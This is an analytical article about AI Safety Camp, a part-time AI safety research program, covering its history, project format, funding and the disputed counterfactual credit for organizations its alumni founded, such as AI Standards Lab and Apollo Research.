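# AI Safety Camp as an Incubator of AI Safety Organizations and Projects

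## AI Safety Camp and its claim to be an incubator

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time research program in which small teams spend about three months on projects meant to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2018 and now runs online once a year, from January to April. Many participants are new to AI safety and fit the camp around a degree or a job. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* (2025), the organizers write that the camp aims to make sure future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all", so it hosts campaigns and policy work to pause or stop AI development as well as technical research.

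Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, started AI Safety Camp. Remmelt Ellen, whom critics and supporters sometimes call the founder, claimed to be "at best a co-founder" in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) and gave Linsefors the credit. GreaterWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, an index of forum posts about the camp, lists a project proposal from February 2018, a report on the first edition dated 7 June and an announcement of the second dated 11 June. Ellen has helped run every edition except the second. Linsefors organized the first, eighth, ninth and tenth, then became an adviser and returned to research. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), joined for the tenth. Kralisch now oversees the conceptual and technical projects, and Ellen oversees those that aim to stop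 or pause AI.

The eleventh edition, AISC11, opened on the weekend of 10 and 11 January 2026. Teams then worked until 19 April, meeting weekly and setting their other hours themselves. Final presentations were planned for 24 to 27 April. The organizers required project leads to work at least ten hours a week, or about 140 hours over fourteen weeks, which equals three and a half weeks of full-time work. Teams use the time very differently. In AISC10, one group built a framework for testing how easily a long conversation can break down a language model's safeguards, while another handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week. An AISC11 team aimed to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI and reach 1,000 subscribers. Its lead told applicants that they were making no commitment beyond the program.

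### From shared brainstorming to a list of projects

For the first five editions, the organizers admitted participants before looking for projects. Participants brainstormed together and formed teams around the ideas they liked. Mentors played little part, as the organizers thought a first attempt at research would be easier in a group. Linsefors came to see this process as messy because some teams agreed only superficially on what they wanted to do. Conditions also varied between editions. In the funding case *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen names AISC3 and AISC4 as the weakest editions. The organizers ran AISC3 across the rooms of a Spanish hotel and had to move AISC4 online in a hurry when the pandemic struck. AISC6, in 2022, is the only edition that has relied on established mentors.

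Since AISC8, in 2023, the camp has reversed this order. Someone with an idea applies as a research lead (the organizers now say "project lead"). An organizer comments on the proposal and helps turn it into a plan. The camp then publishes all the accepted plans together, outsiders apply to the ones they like, and each lead interviews the applicants and picks a team. For AISC11, the organizers guaranteed a one-to-one call to everyone who proposed a project on time. They judged the refined proposal, rather than the first draft, on how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might do, and whether the lead had the skill and time to complete it.

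A research lead does not have to be a mentor, or even the most experienced person on the team. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors argued that proposing a project and working on it is much easier than mentoring people in general, so the camp can draw on many more potential leads than a program that depends on a few well-known researchers. The change also relieved the organizers of selecting team members, which had been a huge job.

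Participants no longer invent projects together. Linsefors acknowledges this loss but thinks the change was worth it. The organizers do most of their work before a project starts. In *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp* (2023), they told prospective leads that the project was "totally in your hands" and that they were "just there at the start".

The new format let the camp grow. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams, or three to four people per team. AISC9 began in January 2024 with 130 participants in 26 projects. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), Linsefors gave a final figure of 159, the most participants of any edition so far, with a staff of two, the smallest so far. Late arrivals or a different way of counting may explain the gap. For AISC10, in 2025, research leads accepted 192 of about 420 applicants for 32 projects,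 or six people per project besides the lead. Together, AISC9 and AISC10 took in more people than the first eight editions combined.

AISC11 was somewhat smaller, at least in projects. Ellen had told donors that $40,000 would pay for an edition with 25 projects and $70,000 for one with 35. The appeal raised $45,115, and the camp's website, *AI Safety Camp*, listed 27 public projects. According to a separate AI Safety Camp donation drive, Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, and the number of stop-or-pause projects doubled to 10. Together that makes 29 projects, so two may have stayed off the public list or fallen through.

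### What the organizers claim

The claim to be an incubator appears most plainly in the AISC11 funding case of December 2024, where Ellen calls the camp "part incubator and part talent funnel". A talent funnel brings newcomers into a field and towards jobs in it, and Ellen cites 43 AI safety jobs that alumni went on to take as evidence of this role. Ellen writes that the camp is an incubator in that it helps experienced researchers "form new collaborations that can last beyond a single edition", and alumni went on to found ten organizations.

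The ten organizations support that definition less strongly than they seem to. A person can attend a camp and start an organization years later with people who were never there. Ellen counts that organization among those founded by alumni, but it is not evidence of a collaboration that began at the camp. A stricter list further down the same page, of organizations "launched out of camp conversations", has only three names. By the end of 2024, about 400 people had gone through nine editions (fewer if returning participants are counted once), so even the more generous count is roughly one organization for every forty participants.

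A person could count as "experienced" enough to lead a research project in AISC11 with one year of a doctorate, an internship at an AI safety organization or an earlier AI Safety Camp. Tristan Williams, a former research lead who commented on Ellen's funding case, doubted having had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR, another part-time research program, and valued the camp for giving more weight to the idea than to the applicant's record. As an incubator, then, the camp serves people who have a project and some relevant experience, but often little reputation.

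Ellen made a separate case to funders for each role. The incubator case was that the camp "seeds epistemically diverse initiatives", meaning projects that start from different beliefs about what the problem is and what might solve it. Ellen's examples, from AISC10, then about to start, were new directions in alignment, research on the limits of controlling AI, neglected legal regulation, and advocacy for slowing AI down. Ellen aimed this case at funders who are unsure which approach to alignment is right, or who doubt that anyone will find one in time. Such funders could support the camp without liking most of its projects, in the hope that one of them produces something unexpectedly valuable.

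Ellen asks for less money for the talent funnel, just enough to keep the program alive. Ellen concedes that the camp is no longer the only program that trains newcomers, and that the field's bigger shortages are now of money for salaries and people who can manage organizations. But Ellen argues that institutions will need trained people if they start taking the risks seriously and hiring, and that keeping the camp going costs less than rebuilding it after its organizers have left for other jobs. The concession weakens the incubator case more than the funnel case, because salaries and management are what a new organization needs next, and the camp supplies neither. It pays small stipends when it has the money ($1,500 to a lead and $1,000 to a team member, by Ellen's figures), but it had none when it called for AISC11 leads.

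Linsefors defends accepting a wide range of projects, arguing that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet and that people find such things only by following their own ideas. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020, led a project in AISC10 and donated to the AISC11 appeal, partly disagreed. Leong thought newcomers cannot be expected to judge a project's worth for themselves and wanted the camp to filter more. Linsefors answered that every project already needs a sensible account of its impact. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* passed on the complaint that the camp's scope is "way too broad" and suggested letting funders pay for only some kinds of project. A low bar is reasonable for an incubator if somebody later picks out the projects that deserve to continue. At AISC, the teams themselves and outside funders do this.

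### How a camp project might turn into something lasting

A month after the funding case (on 22 January 2025, according to GreaterWrong), Linsefors published a theory of change for the camp, describing how its activities are supposed to make AI less dangerous. Someone had remarked during the fundraiser that the camp lacked a clear one. Linsefors stressed that the theory was her own view and that other organizers might weigh things differently.

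She put learning by doing first. Some of what a person needs to know in AI safety can be learned only by trying to achieve something in it, and many people will not try alone. Networking came second, and she counted incubating new teams and projects as part of it, because a long-term collaborator is one of the best things a person can get from meeting others. The projects' results came third, and the chance for participants to test whether the work suits them came fourth.

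Her account of incubation starts with a research lead who has an idea and wants help but does not know who the right people are, and those people have never heard of the lead. A public list of thirty projects attracts much more notice than one unknown person's appeal for collaborators, and many leads have told the organizers that the quality of their applicants impressed them. The people a lead chooses have read the plan and applied to that particular project, so the team starts with roughly the same goal.

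Participants meet few people through their projects, but they see the same ones every week for three months and learn how well they work together when there is something to finish. That is useful to know before starting an organization with someone, and it is hard to learn at a conference. The organizers advise teams not to promise anything beyond the end of the program but encourage those that work well together to continue, and a few do. Linsefors's favorite example is AI Standards Lab, which grew out of an AISC8 project. One of its members, Ariel Gil, argued in a comment on Ellen's funding case that a promising idea may initially fall short of what funders ask for, but volunteers can start work on it at the camp, and early results make it easier to fund. Gil also expected some projects to fail.

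Linsefors acknowledged that most projects end when the camp does. She expected the lessons and contacts to matter more than the results, because three months of part-time work is not much, especially when a team spends the first weeks getting to know each other. Moving online had weakened contact between teams, and the organizers' attempts to compensate mostly failed because participants were too busy with their own projects and the rest of their lives. She said she would not design an event this way if its main purpose were networking.

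Participants on different teams have fewer chances to start talking and find a shared plan online than they had when the camp met in a hotel. The online format matters much less for a project that arrives with a lead and a plan and keeps going after the camp. If the camp still incubates anything, it is more likely to do so through these continued projects than through chance conversations.

Alumni comments on Ellen's funding case fit her ranking. Most commenters describe skills, encouragement or a way into the field, and only a few describe work that continued after their edition of the camp. They were supporting a fundraiser, and several had donated to it. Their enthusiasm is therefore unsurprising, but they also had good reason to mention any lasting team they had.

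### Incubation on purpose

In AI Safety Camp's 2024 funding case, incubation mostly happens after the camp, when people decide to stay together. The organizers have since begun to use the word for their own work at the start. In the donation drive before AISC11, they let donors earmark gifts to "scale project incubation". The money would go to future salaries, to give organizers more time to guide promising proposals and get applicants to examine their core assumptions.

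In its Manifund fundraiser for AISC12, AI Safety Camp writes that it is "looking into incubating projects" in areas it considers crucial and neglected, particularly slowing down AI development. It also plans to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously. The organizers put the basic cost of the edition at up to $126,000. Funding between $126,000 and $180,000 would let them plan further ahead, which they call especially valuable for research agendas that the camp hosts repeatedly. At the top of that range, they would look for another organizer. Counting only new organizations misses the continuity of agendas that return each year with new team members.

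These are intentions, and the next edition has not begun. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed 13 to 29 November 2026 as the application period for its teams. Leads usually choose their teams in December and start work in mid-January.

MATS, the largest research training program in AI safety, now has a residency with an incubation track for people who may later launch an organization. According to cleverhack, residents earn between $155,000 and $285,000 a year for six to 24 months of full-time work. By comparison, AI Safety Camp's AISC12 budget allots each project up to $1,000 for tools and computing.

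## Which organizations the camp counts, and what links them to it

An organization can owe its start to AI Safety Camp in different ways. A team can continue its camp project after the three months and eventually set up an organization to do the work. People who met through the camp can start something new together. Or a past participant can found an organization years later with people who never took part. People might say that any of these "came out of the camp", but each claim needs different evidence. For the first, the organization has to match the camp project in its people and its subject. For the second, somebody has to say who met whom. The third is the loosest claim and only requires a founder's name on an old list of participants.

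### The ten names

In the AISC11 funding case, Ellen gives the total of ten organizations without saying which they are. Readers can work them out from a later paragraph that lists the positions alumni went on to take. Most of the entries are jobs and internships, but exactly ten include at least one founder, with at least sixteen founders in total. Ellen doesn't name the founders or say which editions of the camp they attended, and abbreviates the names of several organizations.

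Of the ten, only Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab also appear on Ellen's shorter list of organizations "launched out of camp conversations". For the other seven, Ellen says only that one or two alumni were among the founders.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), evaluators working for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn recommended $64,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS). In the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended up to $706,000 for the group, listed there as the "Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group". Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, lists Jan Kulveit as the group's leader and Prague as its location.

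The table below gives the founding year after an organization's name where the date is confirmed. "Alumni founder" means that Ellen reports no closer link to the camp than a founder who attended it.

| Organization | Founders who were alumni | Link to the camp | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Lab (2023) | Two or more, including Ariel Gil | Continues an AISC8 project | Funders still backed it in 2025; work in 2026 unconfirmed |
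| AI Safety Support (2020) | Two, probably Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn | Contact through the camp | Paused indefinitely in July 2023 |
| Arb Research | Two, probably including Gavin Leech | "Camp conversations" | Unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | Two, names unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Active |
| ACS | Two, names unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Funders still backed it in 2025 |
| Stop AI | One, name unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Unconfirmed |
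| Leap Labs | One, name unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Unconfirmed |
| AISAF (full name unconfirmed) | Two, names unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Unconfirmed |
| ERO (probably the Existential Risk Observatory) | One, name unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Unconfirmed |
| BlueDot (probably BlueDot Impact) | One, name unconfirmed | Alumni founder | Unconfirmed |

Some of these seven may have closer ties to the camp than the table suggests. Ellen mentions helping to start efforts to slow down AI, including Stop AI, so an organizer as well as a former participant links it to the camp. At Apollo Research, alumni took four jobs in addition to the two founder positions. One alumnus, Lucius Bushnaq, writes that the project he started at AISC6 continued for two more years, first on grants and then at Apollo. Part of Apollo's early research therefore began at the camp, although this does not show that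 the company itself did.

The list of ten also omits some projects. Modeling Cooperation, which started as a team at AISC3, is missing, although it has lasted longer than many organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was still recommending money for it in 2025, with the nonprofit Convergence Analysis as the receiving charity. AGI Inherent Non-Safety, an AISC7 project on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, is also missing. It received two grants totaling $305,000. Ellen, who leads a project with the researcher Anders Sandberg, reports exactly the same sum for that project. Marcel Mir, a lawyer who joined AISC9 straight after a master's degree, describes a smaller example. Mir's team set out to design a simple technical way for companies to meet a European rule on disclosing training data. The project led to a submission to a consultation by the European Union's AI Office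 and attracted interest from artists' organizations.

A count of founders misses projects like these, which kept going after the camp without becoming separate organizations.

### AI Standards Lab: a project that carried on

AI Standards Lab is the clearest continuation of a camp project. Ellen's list of grants to camp projects includes an AISC8 entry called "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI", with $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, and two other grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records show the same $184,000 as a 2024 recommendation for AI Standards Lab together with Holtman Systems Research, the business of the standards expert Koen Holtman. The foundation Good Ventures lists the $200,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended for the lab's work on AI standards and risk management frameworks. Ellen and the funders therefore treat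 the camp project and the lab as the same undertaking. Gil, who took part in AISC8, also calls the lab "originally" a camp project.

The subject carried over too. "High-risk" is a category in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards are supposed to spell out what a company has to do. A company that follows an officially recognized standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, so the people who write the standard have much influence over what the law means in practice. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) explains that the European Commission asked for standards to support the Act's high-risk provisions, and that a joint committee of European standards bodies, JTC21, is drafting them. Holtman helped update the guide in June 2025 as the lab's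 standards expert.

In October 2024, six people at the lab published *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a long catalog of ways in which general-purpose AI can cause harm and of measures that might prevent it. The catalog covers short-term and long-term risks and is meant to help regulators and people who write safety standards. Gil and Holtman are among its authors. Most camp teams that produce a paper stop after that, but this group was still publishing together more than a year after its edition ended.

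On a personal website, Gil writes that the lab, now a registered US charity, supported the European standards and was a "key contributor" to the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code sets out how companies that make such models can meet their duties under the Act. Gil co-founded the lab, and many others contributed to the Code, so it is hard to tell how much the lab shaped it. The catalog and Holtman's work on the guide are firmer evidence of what the lab does.

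Gil has since moved to an advisory and board role and now manages technical research at Pivotal Research. The lab stayed open when Gil stepped back from daily work. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended up to $328,000 in general support for the lab and Holtman's business, including $100,000 that depended on other donors also giving. The recommendation does not show what the lab has done in 2026.

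### Arb Research and AI Safety Support: people who met through the camp

Ellen also lists AI Standards Lab under "camp conversations", but the phrase suits the other two organizations on that list better. One of them, Arb Research, is a consultancy, and Longterm Wiki names Gavin Leech as a co-founder. Ellen says that Arb has two founders who are camp alumni and that it grew out of conversations at the camp, but does not say who took part, at which edition, or what they planned. Arb later studied the camp's results, so its origin also affects how far readers can treat it as an independent evaluator.

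AI Safety Support is better documented but harder to classify. Ellen counts two alumni founders there, presumably Linsefors, who started the camp, and JJ Hepburn, who took part in AISC3, helped organize AISC4 and then joined her at the new organization. Linsefors is an alumna only in the sense that she ran the first edition, and she already had the contacts and standing that newcomers go to a camp to find. The camp did more for Hepburn, who went from participant to organizer to a full-time role in about two years. Linsefors organized neither of Hepburn's two editions, so the two may have met through people around the camp rather than on a team.

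The initiative had a web page by May 2020 and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. Linsefors announced it to the effective altruism community on 19 November, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. Much like the camp, it aimed to help people who wanted to work on AI safety but had not found a way into the field. It offered practical help at any time of year, whereas the camp gave people a three-month project.

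Anyone new to the field could book a call with either founder. Twice a month they held an online discussion day with a talk and small-group conversations, timed once for Europe and the Americas and once for Asia and the Pacific. They kept a calendar of other groups' events and a long page of links to study guides and research agendas. They also helped run a Slack group that someone else had created for alignment researchers. They were about to start pairing newcomers with mentors, and because the field was so young, a third-year doctoral student was senior enough to be a mentor. Later the organization added free health coaching and a website about training programs.

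In the first year, the founders lived largely on donations, and they told readers that a large donation they were counting on had been delayed. Larger grants followed. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund had each given AI Safety Support $200,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given $25,000.

The smallest of these grants, from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had the largest effect on who ran the organization. The LTFF pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes the grant as six months' salary for Hepburn to continue one-to-one support and "transition AI Safety Support". Evan Hubinger, who wrote the entry, called Hepburn motivated and competent but said that the organization had an "unclear future". The fund wanted to support Hepburn whatever happened to the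 organization.

Years later, Linsefors wrote that she and Hepburn had applied together, and that the committee had decided it did not like her personally and agreed to pay only Hepburn. She accepted that this was the committee's decision to make, but it hurt her enough that she left AI safety and effective altruism for a year. Hubinger's entry does not mention her, but that is weak evidence for or against her account, because the fund was explaining a grant it had made, and it lets grantees read such reports before it publishes them. Linsefors eventually came back to the camp, and has thanked Ellen for hiring her when she was the one who was, in her words, "toxic to grant makers".

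Hepburn kept AI Safety Support going for another two years. On 30 July 2023 he published a post headed "Shutting down AI Safety Support". He called the closure an indefinite pause and said it had begun some time earlier. He wrote that money was part of the reason but not the only one, and that he was not looking for offers. In the comments, one person who knew the organization attributed the closure entirely to lack of funding, adding that unpaid people tend to move on.

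Hepburn's replies help reconcile the two versions. He agreed that he was burnt out and that the money had gone. AI Safety Support had run out of funds while waiting for the LTFF to decide on an application, and by then Hepburn did not want to be in charge the next time it needed a grant, even if this one came through. He learned only after announcing the pause that the LTFF had itself been short of money. Its silence had already lost him a chance at funding from a private donor who could have paid for a full year, but who hesitated, assuming that the LTFF must know of some problem with the organization. So lack of money did cause the closure, partly through the long wait for a decision, but by the end a grant could no longer have reversed it.

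### What outlived AI Safety Support

The pause ended the support program, but the legal body behind it, an Australian charity called AI Safety Support Ltd, continued. The charity had been acting as a fiscal sponsor, receiving donations for projects that had no charity of their own, and Hepburn said it would keep supporting several of them. The Slack group also stayed open, although he wanted someone else to take it over. A volunteer group called AI Safety Quest was already taking over some of the work with newcomers.

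Hepburn then worked on Ashgro, a US charity whose main business is this kind of sponsorship. Ashgro must have existed before the pause, because Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro* lists a tax filing for the 2022 fiscal year, so it was not a direct successor. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* explains that a sponsored project can immediately accept grants from funders who give only to registered public charities, without spending the time and money to set one up, and can leave its accounts and payroll to Ashgro.

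This arrangement was temporary for the research group Timaeus. Ashgro was to receive Timaeus's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, but by the 2025 round Timaeus had its own corporation to receive the money. Ashgro appears as the receiving charity, alone or with a partner, in eight of the 2025 recommendations.

AI Safety Camp is one of the eight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended up to $200,000 for the camp in 2025, payable to Ashgro, and the camp's donation page, *AI Safety Camp*, also names Ashgro as the camp's host. Ashgro is thus the camp's fiscal sponsor, and a former AISC3 participant now runs it. Ashgro is missing from the list of alumni-founded organizations, though by Ellen's broad definition it should probably count as an eleventh.

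The whole $200,000 of the same grant came from the Freedom Track, one of the fund's three panels of evaluators. The Main Track recommended nothing. Two of the Freedom Track's three members agreed to be named, and both have supported the camp. One is the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise for the camp appears near the top of Ellen's funding case. The other, Nell Watson, donated $200 to that appeal and wrote that the camp had supported Watson's own projects over several editions. The fund does not publish how each member voted. People who know a program well are often best placed to judge it, but their support does not independently confirm the organizers' claims.

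### What the camp can say about them

The organizers can fairly say that AI Standards Lab's work began in a camp team, and they can name the edition, the project and the grants that followed. The lab's later influence on European rules is harder to credit to the camp, because it took two more years of work and several hundred thousand dollars that the camp did not provide.

For Arb Research and AI Safety Support, the organizers can say that the camp or the people around it brought founders together, as long as they are specific. A funder learns much more from "A former participant joined the camp's initiator to start AI Safety Support" than from "alumni founded AI Safety Support", and can see that one of the two founders did not need the camp to introduce her to the field. Ellen's claim about Arb would be stronger with the same kind of detail.

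The organizers can say that people who attended AI Safety Camp later founded the remaining seven organizations, from Apollo Research to BlueDot. They would need to know when and with whom each founder had the idea before they could say that the camp incubated any of them.

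## Would the organizations exist without the camp?

AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, but its founders might have met and taken up the same subject some other way. A close link to the camp makes an effect more likely without measuring it. The measure a funder needs is the camp's counterfactual effect: the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the camp never run. For any one organization, the argument that the camp made a difference has three premises:

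1. The founders attended the camp.
2. Attending changed whether they started the organization, or when.
3. No other route open to them would have done the same.

People other than Ellen confirm the first premise for four of the ten organizations. Gil and Hepburn have described their own editions. Arb Research discloses that its two directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, are alumni. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, mentions in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that he took part in the 2021/22 edition. For the other six, Ellen's list is the only evidence, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. The second and third premises are much harder to establish.

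### What alumni say about their own careers

Most of the evidence for the second premise is in the comments under Ellen's AISC11 funding case. Three of the commenters work or worked at organizations on the list:

- **Ariel Gil (AI Standards Lab)** guesses that, without the camp project, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later. Gil adds that the European standards then nearing completion would have been "a lot weaker".
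- **JJ Hepburn (AI Safety Support)** calls the camp one of the most pivotal moments in his career and says it probably brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months.
- **Lucius Bushnaq (Apollo Research)** thinks it likely that without AISC6 he would have started working in AI safety a year or more later, and "plausible" that he would never have done so.

All three estimate when they would have found work in the field, not whether an organization would exist. Gil's estimate comes closest to answering the second question, because the work was the lab itself. Hepburn joined an initiative with Linsefors, who might have started it alone or with somebody else if Hepburn had arrived 18 months later. Bushnaq is a research scientist at Apollo, and nothing indicates that he helped found it.

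They were also writing on a page that asked for money for the camp. Gil gave $100 and Bushnaq $5,500, while the page shows no donation from Hepburn. Bushnaq had already given €5,000 a year earlier. Donors presumably mean what they say about the camp, but they can still be wrong, because they can't observe the career they would have had without it. Alumni who drifted out of the field had little reason to visit the page. Ellen also understandably picked out the best material, soon quoting Gil's comment at the top of the appeal.

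Another commenter, who signs as Sam, met collaborators at AISC3, ran a survey with them on scenarios for existential risk from AI, and "probably wouldn't have done it otherwise". This claim is more useful because it is specific about the edition, the people and the work. None of the three alumni above says as much about an organization.

In a comment on Arb Research's assessment of the camp, Leech wrote that the camp mainly gave him a "hero licence", meaning social encouragement and less uncertainty about going ahead. That could plausibly turn a participant into a founder. He guessed that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed that encouragement, and that it works 20 times better in person. If he is right, the online camp probably produces fewer founders in this way than the early editions did.

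### Starting sooner and starting at all

"A year later" and "never" are very different answers, and a count of organizations treats them alike. A rough way to combine them is:

*Effect of the camp = (chance that the organization would never have started × its total value) + (chance that it would have started later × the value of the months gained)*

In a hypothetical example, an organization does work worth 100 points over its lifetime, and starting a year later would reduce that by 10 points. Without the camp, there is a 20% chance that nobody would have started it, a 50% chance that the founders would have started it a year later, and a 30% chance that they would have started it at the same time. The camp's expected effect is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 10, or 25 points. Counting the whole organization as the camp's achievement would credit the camp with all 100.

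The result depends heavily on the chance that an organization would never have existed without the camp. If that chance is 2% instead of 20%, and the chance of a year's delay rises to 68%, the effect falls to 8.8 points. But alumni mostly estimate the delay. Only Bushnaq mentions that something might never have happened, and he is talking about his own career.

Delay matters far more when the work has a deadline. Suppose the organization wants to influence a technical standard that will soon be finished, so that starting a year earlier is worth 60 points. With the original chances, the effect is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 60, or 50 points. AI Standards Lab may have faced such a deadline. Gil described the European standards as close to completion in January 2025, so a lab that started a year later would have missed much of the drafting. AI Safety Support had no such deadline, so an 18-month delay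 would have mattered mainly to the newcomers who needed help in those months.

A full calculation would also subtract the value of whatever the founders would have done instead, which might have been nearly as useful. Even so, the camp could easily ask the founders on its list the question MATS put to its alumni in a 2024 survey. MATS recorded whether the program had sped up an outcome by more or less than six months, or whether possibly or probably "no version of this" would have happened without it.

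### Apollo Research, which two programs claim

Two founders of Apollo Research, a London organization that works on technical alignment, attended the camp, and Hobbhahn is presumably one of them. The LTFF gave $125,000 to Modularity, the AISC6 project that Bushnaq later continued at Apollo. In January 2024, Bushnaq thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, had attended the camp.

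Hobbhahn himself gives the camp a smaller role. In his comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he wrote that he had learned a lot there and that it influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. He found the camp "less impactful" than MATS, which did not surprise him because MATS is full-time and in person.

He joined MATS in the winter of 2022/23, after the camp, and was mentored by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. MATS quotes him on its website: "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could see what everyone was working on, get to know people and follow their progress without making a commitment.

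The MATS survey contains a very similar answer, that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has since attributed that answer to Hobbhahn too, so it is not independent evidence. Still, it is a founder's direct statement about an organization, and the camp has no equally explicit statement about any of its ten organizations.

Hobbhahn's explanation closely resembles Linsefors's account of how the camp incubates teams, but he credits MATS in Apollo's case. The camp may have mattered earlier, by drawing Hobbhahn far enough into the field that he applied to MATS, but he does not say he would have stayed out without the camp.

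Bushnaq ranks the two programs in the opposite order. He wrote that MATS could not have replaced the camp for him, and that without the camp there was "a good chance" he would never have become an AI safety researcher. Both men can be right, because the camp may have been decisive for Bushnaq's career but not for Apollo's existence. Without him, Apollo might well have existed with a different interpretability agenda.

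The third premise, that no other route would have worked, is therefore weak for Apollo. It is probably stronger for people who came through the earliest editions. Bushnaq, reporting a conversation with Linsefors, says that before the first camp most people told the organizers that AI safety training programs were unnecessary, and hardly any existed. MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, too late to be an alternative for Hepburn at AISC3. Gil joined the camp in 2023, when there were more alternatives. Linsefors argues that the camp still reaches people whom MATS would turn down or who cannot leave a job to attend it, and that some of them go on to MATS later. This supports the premise for some participants, but someone would have to check whether they include the founders.

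MATS also claims at least two of the camp's ten organizations. Its call for applications for summer 2026 names Apollo and Leap Labs among the start-ups that its alumni co-founded, and a staff biography on its website calls Leap Laboratories "a spin out of MATS".

Adding the two programs' counts together counts Apollo and Leap Labs twice. Removing the duplicates does not solve the problem, because the programs' counterfactual effects do not add up to their combined effect. Suppose Apollo needed both programs. Apollo would not exist without either one, so each program has an effect of one organization, and the effects sum to two. Now suppose either program would have been enough. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, although Apollo would not exist if both had been missing.

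The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. In both of the imagined cases, the camp and MATS would each get half the credit for Apollo. These shares add up to one, but a donor couldn't use them to work out what would be lost if the camp closed, which is the whole organization in the first case and nothing in the second.

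In a comment on Arb Research's assessment, Kidd said that Shapley values are difficult to work out because some researchers had been through both programs. He suggested judging each program by how well it does its job at its stage of a researcher's development. Linsefors rejected the idea of stages, because people enter the camp at very different points and some return after leading a project of their own. Her objection is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared credit. She said that Arb would deal with that problem by asking alumni directly.

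### What Arb Research measured

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, Arb Research, January 2024) remains the most systematic attempt to estimate the camp's effects. It measures how many researchers the camp adds to the field but does not estimate how many organizations it creates.

For its assessment, Arb surveyed participants from all editions, and 24 of them, about a tenth, replied. Four said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. (A later passage of the assessment mentions five respondents who called it pivotal, without explaining the difference.) Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, whether or not they had replied.

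Of these 101 people, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards. Arb then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the total, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. From this, Holton estimated with 70% confidence that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp.

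The assessment converts this rate into a cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The cost ranges from $6,000, with the lower budget and the higher rate, to $60,000, with the higher budget and the lower rate. The other two combinations give $12,000 and $30,000, which the organizers quoted to donors.

Holton and Yagudin also give a much lower rate. If nobody who ignored the survey changed course because of the camp, the four pivotal cases are 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. They do not calculate a cost per researcher at that rate, but on the same assumptions it would be between about $37,000 and $187,000. The true rate is probably higher, since some people who changed course because of the camp probably didn't answer the survey. The estimate depends heavily on eight people whose reasons Arb had to infer from their publications.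 Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it.

The method is particularly poor at detecting incubation. To count as a new researcher, a tracked participant needed a publication apart from the camp project and any work that followed from it. This rule sensibly distinguishes a career from a single project, but a team could continue its camp project for years without adding to the total. For the founders, Arb simply reproduced the organizers' list. Survey respondents named Apollo Research, AI Safety Fundamentals (a course run by BlueDot) and AI Standards Lab as later projects they had worked on with people from the camp. Of these, Holton and Yagudin describe only AI Standards Lab as a direct result of camp work.

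Results from AISC4 to AISC6 may not apply to other editions either. Jan Kulveit, whose research group is among the ten organizations, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants for anyone to evaluate them as one program. Holton answered that this was why he had tracked three consecutive online editions. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated a later edition for the LTFF, thought its research leads were markedly worse than in earlier years, so he did not trust a forecast based on past editions. Of the alumni quoted above, Gil took part after the tracked editions and Hepburn before them.

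### Who paid for the assessment

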